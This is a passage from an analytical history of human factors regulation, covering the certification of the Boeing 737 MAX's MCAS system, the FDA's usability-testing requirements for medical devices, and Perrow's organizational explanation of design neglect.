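Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That classification determined how much protection the design needed. The classification depended on pilots noticing the movement easily, trimming against it immediately and following procedures they had memorized.

An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), examined the timing. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that FAA guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognize a failure and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so Boeing expected a movement of about

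0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

before the pilot stopped it, which should have been easy to overcome. The first activation on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, long enough for about 2.7 degrees at that rate.

JATR found no studies that supported the four seconds. The FAA had written the guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and manufacturers had turned it into an assumption about airline pilots. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

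Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded, but its engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots' control columns therefore didn't shake, and their displays matched. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to measure the response to the movement whatever its cause. But the cause greatly affected what pilots saw and heard, so the pilots in the simulator had a much easier problem to diagnose than the accident crews did.

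Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would trim the aircraft fully after each. The House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. This was a good reason to run more tests, although a single test cannot establish how long pilots usually take.

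NTSB investigators found that the three crews who faced the failure responded in three different ways, and none matched Boeing's assumptions. The crew that landed safely the day before the Lion Air crash showed that the failure was survivable, and some commentators blamed the pilots. But Boeing expected crews to use a procedure for a stabilizer that keeps moving. MCAS moved it, stopped, and started again after the pilots intervened, which made the failure harder to recognize.

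### Section 21.101 and the twelfth derivative

A completely new airliner has to meet the current design rules. Section 21.101, often called the Changed Product Rule, covers changes to an existing one. It starts from the same position, that the changed aircraft must meet the rules in force on the date of the application, but it has exceptions. As the FAA summarized them when it adopted section 25.1302, a manufacturer can keep to older rules in four situations:

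- the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the part in question;
- meeting the newer rule would not contribute materially to safety;
- meeting it would be impractical, because the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit.

Some exceptions of this kind are necessary. If fitting a more efficient engine meant recertifying every door and seat, manufacturers would have less reason to improve the aircraft they already sell.

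The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had correctly followed the process for reviewing changes to an aircraft, but that process covered only the parts that a change might affect. The angle of attack sensors were outside the review because they were the same as on the previous generation and MCAS did not affect them. JATR wanted the FAA to also review unchanged parts that might affect the new or changed ones.

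Boeing also obtained exceptions from parts of the current rule on cockpit alerts. It argued that the MAX would replace the previous generation and that differences between the two might confuse pilots who already flew the older one. This is a respectable human factors argument, since consistency does prevent mistakes. It depended on MAX pilots being experienced 737 pilots, but airlines such as Air Canada bought the MAX as their first 737.

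### Whether section 25.1302 applied

Some documents suggest that the American rule, section 25.1302, did not apply to the MAX. EASA's *Boeing 737* (2025), the European data sheet for the aircraft, gives 30 June 2012 as the date for determining which requirements applied to the first MAX model. The rule took effect a year later, on 2 July 2013. The data sheet also lists the American certification basis as Amendments 25-0 through 25-137, plus 25-141. That list omits Amendment 25-138, the number under which the Federal Register printed section 25.1302.

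However, JATR members spent two weeks with Boeing's certification records and found that the rule was in the American certification basis. The FAA's data sheet listed exceptions for about 40 regulations but none for section 25.1302, so on paper the rule applied to the whole aircraft. Boeing had chosen to meet some rules that came into force after its application, which may explain why the basis included a rule from 2013. The panel's account is better evidence than the amendment numbers because the panel had access to the certification records.

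Boeing applied the rule to only part of the aircraft. It did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply, and no one assessed it against the rule or designed any human factors tests for it. One possible reason is that the rule covers equipment "intended for flightcrew members' use", and MCAS had no switch or display of its own. Boeing's engineers also did not regard it as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version. But the tanker's version worked differently, and in 2016 Boeing extended the MAX's version to low speeds. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had reassessed the hazard in a simulator after that change. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the later software.

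In Europe, the MAX had to meet Amendment 11 of EASA's rules, which took effect in July 2011 and included the European version of section 25.1302. That section therefore applied by default, subject to a table of exceptions for the aircraft. In any case, it did not stop EASA from approving the first MAX model, with MCAS, on 27 March 2017, 19 days after the FAA.

The rule had a clearer role after the accidents. The FAA's preliminary summary of its review of the redesigned aircraft (2021) lists compliance reports under section 25.1302 among the main certification work. Its fuller summary (2022) identifies three separate safety issues with MCAS: it relied on one sensor, it issued repeated commands, and it had too much control over the stabilizer. The new software compares both sensors, activates once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it with the column. Like Fiat Chrysler's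 automatic Park software, the redesign made safety depend less on the user noticing a problem in time.

### Reviewers who worked for Boeing

The FAA delegated many of its findings of compliance on the MAX to Boeing employees. Most aviation regulators delegate in some form because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the technology. JATR doubted that the FAA could supervise this much delegation, though it did not object to delegation itself.

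Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of Boeing aircraft. These numbers somewhat exaggerate the imbalance, since supervising work takes fewer people than doing it. But some of those engineers had little experience, and the FAA had very few human factors specialists in its whole certification organization.

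The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. Boeing had spread its description of the system across several documents and did not update some of them when it extended MCAS to low speeds, so an FAA engineer who read everything on time could still have missed the change. Boeing also submitted its hazard analysis too late for the FAA to influence the design.

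The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also had to try to settle problems inside the company before taking them to the agency. JATR saw signs of "undue pressure" on them, and the FAA's own interviews had led to a formal finding on the same subject. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Though made in hindsight, that judgment is plausible, because the reliance on one sensor was not hard to see once someone looked at the whole system.

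The House committee went further and attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the phrase is a political judgment as well as a finding. The staff also argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system was broken. JATR's evidence suggests a somewhat different problem, since Boeing had not applied one of the most relevant regulations to MCAS, although it was in the certification basis.

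Human factors had a substantial formal role in the MAX's certification, since the rule was binding and the FAA could have withheld approval. But the FAA had too few specialists to notice that human factors evidence on MCAS was missing, and because no one had required that evidence, its absence did not delay approval.

### The commercial value of avoiding simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots who flew the previous generation of the 737 to qualify on the MAX with what the FAA calls Level B training, which they could complete on a computer. Avoiding simulator sessions made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. According to the House committee, Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if pilots needed simulator training.

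This gave Boeing a reason to play down what was new. The committee's staff found minutes of a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. They proposed describing it as part of the existing speed trim system. Under section 25.1302, a new and complex feature needs closer examination, so that description could affect both the training and the human factors review.

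FAA staff questioned the training plan because they were concerned that the combined effect of many small changes might require more than Level B training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for this and that FAA guidance did not require anyone to consider cumulative effects. The FAA accepted the answer on 26 January 2016, according to JATR. Around the same time, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, and the FAA board that assessed training never fully understood the system.

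### The 2020 Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions deal with human factors and closely match the failures on the MAX.

| Problem on the MAX | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing employees approved work that depended on untested assumptions about pilots | The FAA must validate the human factors assumptions itself before it delegates a compliance finding or the review of a safety assessment |
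| FAA staff did not understand MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command |
| The four-second response time had no research behind it | Experts must review the assumptions about pilot response that the FAA and manufacturers use |
| Test pilots stood in for airline pilots | Operational evaluations must include airline pilots with varied experience |
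| Reviewers examined each change separately | The FAA must revise the process for changed designs so that it considers the whole aircraft |
| The FAA had few specialists | The FAA must train certification staff in human factors, and may spend more on hiring specialists |

The limit on delegation is probably the strongest of these, because it applies directly to the FAA, before approval. But an FAA specialist still has to judge whether an assumption is valid, so how well the limit works depends on the agency's staff and methods. The NTSB had already asked the FAA in 2019 to develop better tools for testing assumptions about pilots.

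The FAA has since changed some of its rules. In 2024 it required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal programs for finding and controlling risks. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September, updated the requirements for analyzing system failures, more than 20 years after Europe adopted many of the same changes. The rule mainly concerns hidden equipment failures. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, but they include none of the seven that followed the MAX accidents. The accompanying guidance does cover how manufacturers should justify their assumptions, in response to a 2014 recommendation.

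Section 25.1302 has not changed. JATR had recommended revising the FAA's guidance on it, but a September 2025 list, FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, still shows the original edition. The list may be slightly out of date, since it also includes the old guidance on system safety. A manufacturers' working group at GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations from the MAX investigations and added 15 of its own, on subjects such as pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots.

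Revising section 21.101 is likely to be slow, as adopting section 25.1302 was, because American and foreign regulators have harmonized their versions. Changing Boeing may also be slow. In February 2024, an expert panel the Act created reported that the company still gave human factors too little weight, given its importance to safety.

The Act also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless it had a cockpit alerting system that ranks warnings by urgency. As the deadline approached, two versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, were still awaiting approval. Boeing argued that a different alerting system would make them inconsistent with the MAX aircraft already in service. Congress exempted them that December, on the condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the MAX fleet.

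## How medical device makers came to test their products on users

Boeing used its own test pilots to judge how airline crews would respond to a failure. The FDA, by contrast, expects makers of riskier medical devices to keep their own employees out of the final test and recruit people like the nurses and patients who will use the product. The agency was interested in human factors by the mid-1970s, but its final guidance on this kind of test dates from 2016.

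### An early interest with little power behind it

Peter Carstensen, a systems engineer, joined the FDA in 1974. In *Human Factors Roundtable Part I* (2001), a discussion in the trade magazine MD&DI, he recalled working with a committee on a standard for anesthesia machines. The committee had settled about 80% of the requirements, and most of the rest concerned human factors. Carstensen introduced the members to MIL-STD-1472, the military's standard on designing equipment to suit the people who use it. This led the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical equipment, to set up a human factors committee.

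According to MD&DI, the FDA began to consider human factors when approving devices in the mid-1970s, but the subject gained importance only when the agency extended its manufacturing rules. Congress authorized those rules in 1976. The 1978 version covered how a company made, packed, stored and installed a device, so a company could comply even if its device was confusing to use, as long as it built the device to its specifications.

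The FDA had no identifiable human factors group until 1993, when it formed one with about four people. Carstensen traced both the group and the first talk of design rules to congressional hearings that followed a serious anesthesia incident around 1984. This account relies on one participant's memory, and the gap of about nine years suggests the hearings alone were not enough to get the group formed.

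### The Therac-25 overdoses

The best-known device accidents of the period involved the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

In one case, an operator corrected a mistake in the treatment settings and pressed the return key several times to accept the rest. The screen showed that the machine had verified the settings and the beam was ready. She started the treatment, and the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Leveson and Turner write that it also displayed "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. A sheet on the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

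*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, explains why this mistake was easy to make. The manufacturer had added the return-key shortcut because operators complained that typing in the treatment took too long. After a pause, they could press "P" up to five times before the machine made them reset it. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 malfunctions related to low doses. One operator involved in an accident testified that her training had left her thinking an overdose was virtually impossible.

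Even so, Leveson and Turner called the interface "a side issue". Faulty software delivered the overdoses. A clearer message would not have prevented the first overdose, although it might have stopped the operator from giving another. They still wanted software engineers to have better training in interface design or more help from human factors specialists. They also warned that making an interface easier to use can make it less safe, and the return-key shortcut is an example.

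### From recall statistics to design controls

In January 1990 the FDA published a study of why companies recalled devices. FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) reports the study's finding that design errors accounted for about 44% of the quality problems that led to voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. For 1985 to 1989, FDA's *Human Factors Implications of the New GMP Rule* attributes 45% to 50% of all recalls to poor design.

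Both figures include software bugs and other design faults that would have caused trouble whoever was using the device, so neither measures use error. Dick Sawyer, a human factors scientist at the FDA, said in the MD&DI discussion that a case-by-case review had found many designs that induced errors, but he gave no number. The statistics helped human factors mainly by strengthening a broader argument about design. According to Sawyer, the FDA's device center had to fight very hard to get the word "design" into the Safe Medical Devices Act, which became law on 28 November 1990.

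The Act let the FDA add design controls to its manufacturing rules. The agency proposed them in November 1993 and received comments from about 280 people and groups. It published a working draft in 1995 and received about 175 more. The revision was partly meant to bring the rules into line with international quality standards. The FDA issued the final rule on 7 October 1996. It took effect in June 1997, but the agency waited another year to enforce the design controls. The rule's background section cites recall studies but no individual accident, so the Therac-25 was at most an indirect cause.

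Some manufacturers said design controls would stifle creativity, and the FDA answered that the controls would not apply to research. Others feared that inspectors would second-guess designs they did not understand. The FDA replied that inspectors would look only at a company's procedures, because the statute barred the agency from using design controls to judge whether a device was safe and effective. This protected companies from uninformed criticism, but it also meant that an inspector could find a company's procedures excellent even when its design was poor.

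The rule did not mention human factors by name. The FDA found it implied in three clauses.

| Clause | What the rule requires | What the FDA took it to imply |
|---|---|---|
| Design input | Design requirements that address "the needs of the user and patient" | Studying users and their tasks from the start |
| Design verification | Confirmation that the design meets those requirements | Testing prototypes and reviewing mockups |
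| Design validation | Tests of production units "under actual or simulated use conditions", and a risk analysis | Tests with representative users, and a risk analysis that covers use error |

The FDA was more explicit in its replies to comments, saying that manufacturers should carry out human factors studies from the early stages of design until the interface was final. It also published a primer, *Do It By Design*, to explain the methods to engineers who were new to them. But a company could still argue that its own engineers had simulated a device's use by trying it out on a bench. As late as October 2011, Story told an audience that the design controls "imply" human factors (*FDA Initiatives on Human Factors and Usability for Medical Devices*, 2011).

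Enforcement was weak at first. In the first year of the design controls, FDA investigators found that somewhat more than half of the companies they sampled were doing human factors work, though Sawyer could not say how well. Carstensen told MD&DI that a company that ignored human factors was probably not at high risk of being caught, because the field force was understaffed and some reviewers knew little about it. The agency was also still learning, and Wiklund (2023) recalls in *Wiklund's Perspective* that Carstensen and Sawyer visited several usability laboratories in the late 1990s to see how people ran the tests.

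### Methods from AAMI and the IEC

The design controls required evidence about users but left the methods to manufacturers. Standards committees supplied much of the missing guidance. AAMI's *Human factors design process for medical devices* (HE74, 2001) set out a process for designing an interface, with techniques for analyzing and testing it. AAMI's HE75 (2009) is closer to MIL-STD-1472. It runs to nearly 500 pages of design advice, checklists and case studies, according to MD&DI.

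The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 62366, the standard behind the European usability process described earlier. It sets out the steps for a manufacturer to follow and record, while HE75 also includes advice on the design of controls and displays. Murphy (2006), in *Understanding Usability Standards for Medical Devices*, warned that a standard may not be the easiest place to start learning about usability.

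The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists both HE75 and IEC 62366-1 among the standards the FDA recognizes. A recognized standard gives a company a method that FDA reviewers already know, though following it is voluntary. The AAMI committee included FDA staff, clinicians and consultants. The consultants stood to gain from more testing, but they also knew how to do it.

### Infusion pumps and the 2016 guidance

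Infusion pumps deliver drugs, nutrients and other fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. Matthew Weinger, an anesthesiologist who took part in the MD&DI discussion, suggested that their bad reputation arose because hospitals use many of them, often on very sick patients, and staff must both program and read them.

From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers conducted 87 recalls. The reports don't give a rate of harm per use, because nobody counted the uses. Some involved software defects or mechanical failures rather than confusing interfaces. Still, they showed that serious problems continued more than a decade after the design controls took effect.

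In April 2010 the FDA launched an initiative on infusion pumps and proposed to ask for more evidence before allowing new ones on the market. Its *General Human Factors Information and Resources* lists a staff presentation on the additional usability test data the agency requested in its draft pump guidance.

In June 2011 the FDA followed with draft guidance for devices in general, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices to Optimize Safety*. The timing suggests that the pumps made the agency more willing to ask for test results. But its existing general guidance dated from July 2000, so it might have issued a new version anyway.

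*Final Device Human Factors Guidance* (Moonan, 2016) reports that the final version took four and a half years and drew more than 600 comments. Most were supportive. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported that many asked the FDA to clarify how to choose and train test participants. On 3 February 2016 the agency published the final guidance with a draft list of the devices most in need of human factors review, including ventilators and surgical robots.

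In the guidance, the FDA tells manufacturers to decide what needs attention mainly by how severe the harm could be, whereas ordinary risk analysis combines severity with probability. The FDA considers the probability of a use error very hard to determine, and says people often discover errors only by watching someone use the device. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, however unlikely the mistake may seem.

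### Testing a pump on nurses and patients

Suppose a company has designed a pump for use in hospitals and at home. Before the final test, it lists every task users will perform, considers what could go wrong, and watches people try early versions. Its own employees can take part in these early trials, although they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticize it.

For the final test, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. This pump might have three: hospital nurses, patients at home, and the technicians who maintain it, so the company would recruit at least 45 people, normally all US residents. If the patients' illness tends to impair eyesight or touch, the patient group should include people with those impairments.

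Participants have to perform every critical task in their role. The table shows four of the nurses' tasks, with errors adapted from the FDA's examples.

| Critical task | Error to watch for | Possible result | How the test brings it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the patient's weight | Typing pounds where the pump expects kilograms | A weight-based dose about 2.2 times too high | The patient's chart gives pounds |
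| Change the flow rate | Not confirming the new rate, so the pump keeps the old one | The wrong dose | A telephone rings during programming |
| Purge the tubing | Starting before disconnecting the patient | Fluid or drug enters the patient unintentionally | The nurse changes the tubing on a manikin |
| Pause an alarm | Turning it off permanently | Nobody notices a later problem | An alarm sounds while the nurse is busy |

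The company gives participants only as much training as real users would get, then waits before testing them, because people forget. The wait may be an hour for some devices and a day or more for others. The test uses the final pump, labels and manual in realistic noise and light. The company doesn't tell participants to read the manual or ask them to think aloud, since either would change how they behave. Observers record errors, hesitation and "close calls", in which a participant makes a potentially harmful mistake but recovers in time.

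Some knowledge is hard to observe in a test, so testers ask about it. For example, if a nurse must never use the pump in an oxygen-rich room, the tester asks an open question about the warning instead of staging the hazard. After the test, the tester interviews each participant about every error and difficulty. Participants may not have noticed an error, or may reveal that they got a task right by guessing.

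In the FDA's hypothetical example, three participants start to purge the tubing before disconnecting the patient. The observers cannot tell why, but in interviews all three say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who did the task correctly say the same. The company redesigns the screen and tests it again. This time nobody makes the error or reports confusion, and no new problem appears.

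The FDA sets no acceptable failure rate, so the company cannot dismiss the original result because most participants succeeded. It also cannot simply promise more training, a better label or a fix in the next model. If it wants to rely on new training or labeling, it must show that the change works.

Sometimes a redesign would not help. In another of the FDA's examples, people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood glucose test. They have read the warning and understand the risk, but say "that's just not how I do it". The agency would accept the remaining risk because the meter's benefits outweigh it. It would also accept that the usability test itself caused an error, for example if a participant did not check an expiry date because nobody expects a laboratory to hand out expired parts. A company that attributes many errors to the test may have to run a more realistic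 one.

### What 15 people can reveal

The chance of seeing a problem depends on how many users it affects. If each participant has a probability *p* of running into it, each avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one person runs into it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Users affected | Chance of appearing with 15 participants | With 30 participants |
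|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% |

A test with 15 people can find common problems but often misses rare ones. A company would need about 300 participants for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of users. Even if none of the 15 people makes a particular error, the true error rate could be as high as 18%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

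The FDA warns against using formulas like this to calculate a "correct" sample size. These formulas assume that the probability is known, that it is the same for every participant, and that one problem does not affect the chance of finding another. But a skilled nurse may avoid an error that a tired beginner would make, so a company that recruits mostly skilled nurses will find fewer problems than the formula predicts for nurses in general.

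The agency instead supports its minimum of 15 with an experiment by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people with varying computer experience used a piece of software. Faulkner drew repeated samples from the results. On average, 15 people found 97% of the known problems, and even the worst sample of 15 found 90%. Five people found 86% on average, but only 55% in the worst sample.

Those percentages make 15 people seem more adequate than the formula does, partly because they count only the problems that appeared among the 60 people. A problem affecting 1% of users would have had a 45% chance of appearing in that group. The software was also not a medical device, for which a test could find most of the problems and still miss one that could kill someone.

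The best defense of small tests is that they are meant to find out why an interface causes mistakes, and one clear failure can be enough for that. Testers can also stage rare events. Nurses may seldom face two alarms at once, but all 15 can face them in the laboratory, so what matters is how likely a nurse is to make a mistake when both alarms sound. For mistakes that are rare even in staged events, manufacturers need careful analysis beforehand and good reports from hospitals afterward.

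### Whether the tests have made patients safer

The evidence that manufacturers do more human factors work is stronger than the evidence that this work has reduced patient injuries. The early survey of companies counted their human factors activity, and the reports the FDA receives are a poor measure of harm. Sawyer told MD&DI that the agency might hear of one death when ten had occurred, and that many reports did not identify the design problem.

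Simply comparing injuries before and after 1997 would also mislead. Weinger thought devices had become easier to use by the late 1980s, after some 40 years of refinement to equipment such as anesthesia machines, and then harder to use as manufacturers added microprocessors. If he was right, the design controls took effect while devices were becoming harder to use, so injuries could have risen even if the controls were helping. A fair study would compare similar devices with and without user testing and count how often people used each one.

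Sawyer also noted that most devices with problems in 2001 dated from before the design controls. This could be because the controls worked, or because hospitals had more old devices than new ones. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Focuses On Human Factors To Help Minimize Device Recalls* cites experts who said that some companies neglected human factors and had to recall and redesign products as a result. These examples are limited evidence that the work is a sensible investment, because they leave out companies that neglected it and had no problems.

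The case for the tests therefore rests mainly on how they work. They can expose a confusing purge screen before a hospital buys the pump, and they push the manufacturer to change the screen. That is a good reason to expect some benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

One criticism is that a final test comes too late. By then the company has settled the design and may have paid for production tooling, so it has an incentive to add a warning rather than redesign a screen. The FDA agrees that late changes are harder and more expensive. It says that if a company has done no earlier testing and the final test exposes flaws, that test in effect counts as an early one, and the company must fix the flaws and test again. This gives companies a financial reason to start testing sooner.

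Early tests can find problems cheaply, but manufacturers still need a final test of the product that people will actually use. The FDA pointed out in 1996 that manufacturers often change a prototype to make it easier to produce, and that these changes can affect the interface.

Another critic told the FDA that the proposed verification rules would burden designers with documents that added little to safety. The agency disagreed, saying that the rules were basic to establishing that a design met its approved requirements, including users' needs, and that they were accepted worldwide. It also allowed small companies to adapt their design reviews to their size.

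Records help investigators trace a bad decision, but the critics had a point. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios, runs the test and interprets the failures, and a careful report can hide how easy the test was. The FDA encourages companies to submit their test plan before they recruit participants, so that reviewers can object to it. This is probably the most useful protection against tests run only to complete the paperwork, but submitting a plan is voluntary.

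### The rules in 2026

FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced most of the 1996 rule, including its design controls, with the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026. The new regulation incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, making it binding on manufacturers.

This is a small gain for human factors because usability is now in the binding text, while the 1996 rule only implied it. ISO 13485 lists usability among the requirements a company must set at the start of a design. Andrea Fiala of FDA's human factors team confirmed at a July meeting that manufacturers covered by this part of the standard must comply (transcript of FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, 2026). The regulation still lets each company decide when a validation test is necessary,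 and the minimum of 15 participants is still only a recommendation.

The FDA has also settled which test results it wants to see. The agency never finalized its 2016 list of high-priority devices. In December 2022 it issued a draft that replaced the list with a method for sorting applications by risk, and it finalized that draft on 29 May 2026. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) applies to applications received from 1 August. It complements the 2016 guidance on how to do human factors work, which remains in use.

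The new guidance has three categories, and the FDA used these examples to explain them.

| Product | Category | What the company submits |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects gastrointestinal lesions gets a better algorithm but keeps its interface | 1 | A conclusion and a short summary |
| An implanted infusion pump gets a larger reservoir, and doctors program it as before | 2 | Reasons why the change affects no critical task |
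| A new blood lancet is simple and much like those already on sale | 2 | Reasons why its critical tasks need no new test data |
| The same pump's programmer gets a color touchscreen and new icons | 3 | A full report with a new validation test |

Under the 2022 draft, the lancet would have needed a test because using it involves critical tasks. The final version adds a question about how familiar and complex the interface is and how well existing safeguards work. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, thinks the change may spare some companies from submitting test data but leaves room for disagreement about what counts as complex. Lenz also expects reviewers to keep asking for test results. Every applicant using the FDA's electronic form now has to choose a category, so more companies may test their products.

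The categories determine only what a company sends to the FDA, and a company in category 1 still has to meet the regulation's usability requirements. But if reviewers see only a short summary, they have to trust the company's judgment that users will not be affected. That judgment could be wrong for the lesion software, because a new algorithm that gives fewer false alarms may lead doctors to trust it more and check less, even though nothing on the screen has changed. The FDA's 2016 examples include the reverse case, in which a user ignores a real overheating warning because the device has given so many false ones.

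Human factors now meets all four tests for having a formal place in the engineering of devices that need FDA review. The regulation requires usability work, the agency has a team dedicated to human factors, riskier products need a test report, and the FDA can keep a product off the market if it still has serious use errors that a practical redesign could remove. The protection is weaker for the many low-risk devices that companies can sell without a review, since the FDA may learn of a confusing design only after someone has been hurt.

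## Which forces did the work in the historical cases

Each of these industries had evidence of bad design for years before anyone required companies to act on it. In a 1982 report for the Navy's research office, the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain this kind of neglect by looking at what engineers' organizations reward. He gave little weight to the idea that engineers are ignorant of users or despise them.

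### Perrow's explanation

Perrow began by asking who suffers from a bad design. With a warship's boiler or a reactor control room, the operators do. The engineer who drew the panel will probably never hear about the problems. Senior managers hear little about them, perhaps after they have awarded the next contract. They also discount what they hear, because operators who complain about their equipment sound as if they are excusing their own mistakes.

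Managers had other reasons not to look closely. Years passed between specification and delivery, while Navy officers in design and procurement changed jobs every two or three years. Speed and power were easier to sell than simple maintenance. Even when everyone knew about a bad design, managers might judge that it did them little harm.

Engineers work to the standards that their managers and engineering schools set. According to Perrow, they had learned to value compact layouts, new equipment, low purchase costs and off-the-shelf parts. Operators want proven equipment, with controls they can reach and tell apart. A row of identical switches suits the engineer because it is cheap and tidy, but an operator can easily flip the wrong one.

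A company can hire human factors engineers to correct this, but Perrow thought they had too little power to do it. There were probably far fewer than 10,000 of them in the United States, so they had few allies elsewhere in their organizations, and they had no discretionary money or staff. Much of their evidence was qualitative, but they had to present it to people who trusted numbers. Managers also saw them as defenders of the operators, whom most organizations already blamed for failures.

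### The knob on the Boeing 767

Perrow heard at Boeing that the design of a navigation radio for the 767 was nearly final and its knobs were still very hard to turn, even though human factors specialists had worked on the cockpit from the beginning. A specialist tried the knobs, compared them with others in the cockpit, and reported the problem to the designers, who rejected the complaint.

The specialist then tested the knob and found that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn it. The designers rejected that too. The specialist then spent a lot of time measuring the force needed to turn knobs on the 727, 737 and 747, and gave a formal presentation. The radio's knobs were significantly stiffer, and the designers finally agreed there was a problem. Boeing had already ordered the equipment, and someone informally estimated the cost at about half a million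 dollars.

The designers reasonably asked how the knob compared with others that pilots already used. But the second complaint should have settled the matter, because a knob that half of men can't turn is badly designed even if the 727 has one like it. The story is secondhand and comes from one side, but it took place at a company that Perrow admired for its human factors work.

### What Perrow wanted managers to do

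Most of Perrow's remedies were for top managers, and many were informal. He advised managers to seat human factors specialists near the designers, in groups of roughly five to nine, and to send promising design engineers to work with them for a while. He also suggested that managers learn the specialists' names, marry one (the last item on his list), and invite one to important meetings, even if she said nothing.

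He also proposed formal measures. Contracts would require proof that designers had considered human factors, and a specialist would sign off on the relevant designs. Equipment would come with a short questionnaire that operators could mail back anonymously.

Navy contracts already called for some of this, including the specialist's signature on drawings, but the requirements often failed. This fits Perrow's view that written orders were useful mainly as legal support for disciplining someone, and that designers took their cues from what managers visibly cared about.

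"Most of this is conjecture," Perrow wrote of his account of how organizations influence designers. He knew of no systematic studies or even good case studies.

### The four cases compared

The histories of military equipment, control rooms, cockpits and medical devices allow a rough check.

| | Military equipment | Nuclear control rooms | Airliner cockpits | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
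| First good evidence | Reports on pilots' errors, 1947 | Lockheed study, 1976 | FAA team's report, 1996 | FDA recall study, 1990 |
| Triggering event | None found | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Nagoya crash, 1994 | No single event |
| Binding text | Missile design standards, 1957; MIL-STD-1472, 1968 | NRC orders after the accident; regulation, 1982 | European rule, 2007; US rule, 2013 | Design controls, 1996 |
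| Years from evidence to text | 10 and 21 | 6 to the regulation | 11 and 17 | 6 |
| Who enforced it | The armed services, as buyers | NRC | EASA and the FAA | FDA |
| What weakened it | From 1996 to 2011, the document on contractors' work was only a handbook | NRC research lapsed in the 1980s, and utilities ordered few new plants | Exceptions for modified aircraft; too few FAA specialists | Thin enforcement at first; many low-risk devices need no review |

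The intervals depend on where one starts counting. The 1947 reports were about cockpits, so one could count from them and get 60 years for civil aviation's general rule instead of 11. The FDA's recall study was about design faults in general. A difference of a few years between columns therefore means little.

### What accidents changed

Three Mile Island is the clearest case of an accident speeding up regulation. The Lockheed team had asked for a standard in 1976, but the request led to more research instead. The NRC had a regulation within three years of the accident.

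But accidents do not reliably have this effect. The near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977 changed little. After the Nagoya crash, Europe took 13 years to issue its rule and the United States took 19. The FAA was trying to agree on a text with the Europeans, while the NRC could act alone and had its own reputation to defend. No single accident prompted the military standards or the FDA's design controls.

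Accidents explain even less about what the rules contained. Most of what the NRC required was older than the accident. The main exception is the 2020 Act, which Congress wrote closely around what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX. A rule on pilot error already existed by then, so investigators could show exactly where MCAS had got through the process. An accident may teach more about existing rules than about what a first rule should require, although one case is weak evidence.

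### Regulators and buyers with the power to refuse

In all four industries, human factors work became compulsory only when somebody who could reject the product asked for it. Before that, good findings went unused, as with the Air Force's altimeter and the Lockheed studies of control rooms. Bidders for Navy contracts even had a reason to leave out human factors work that the Navy had not requested, because it raised their price.

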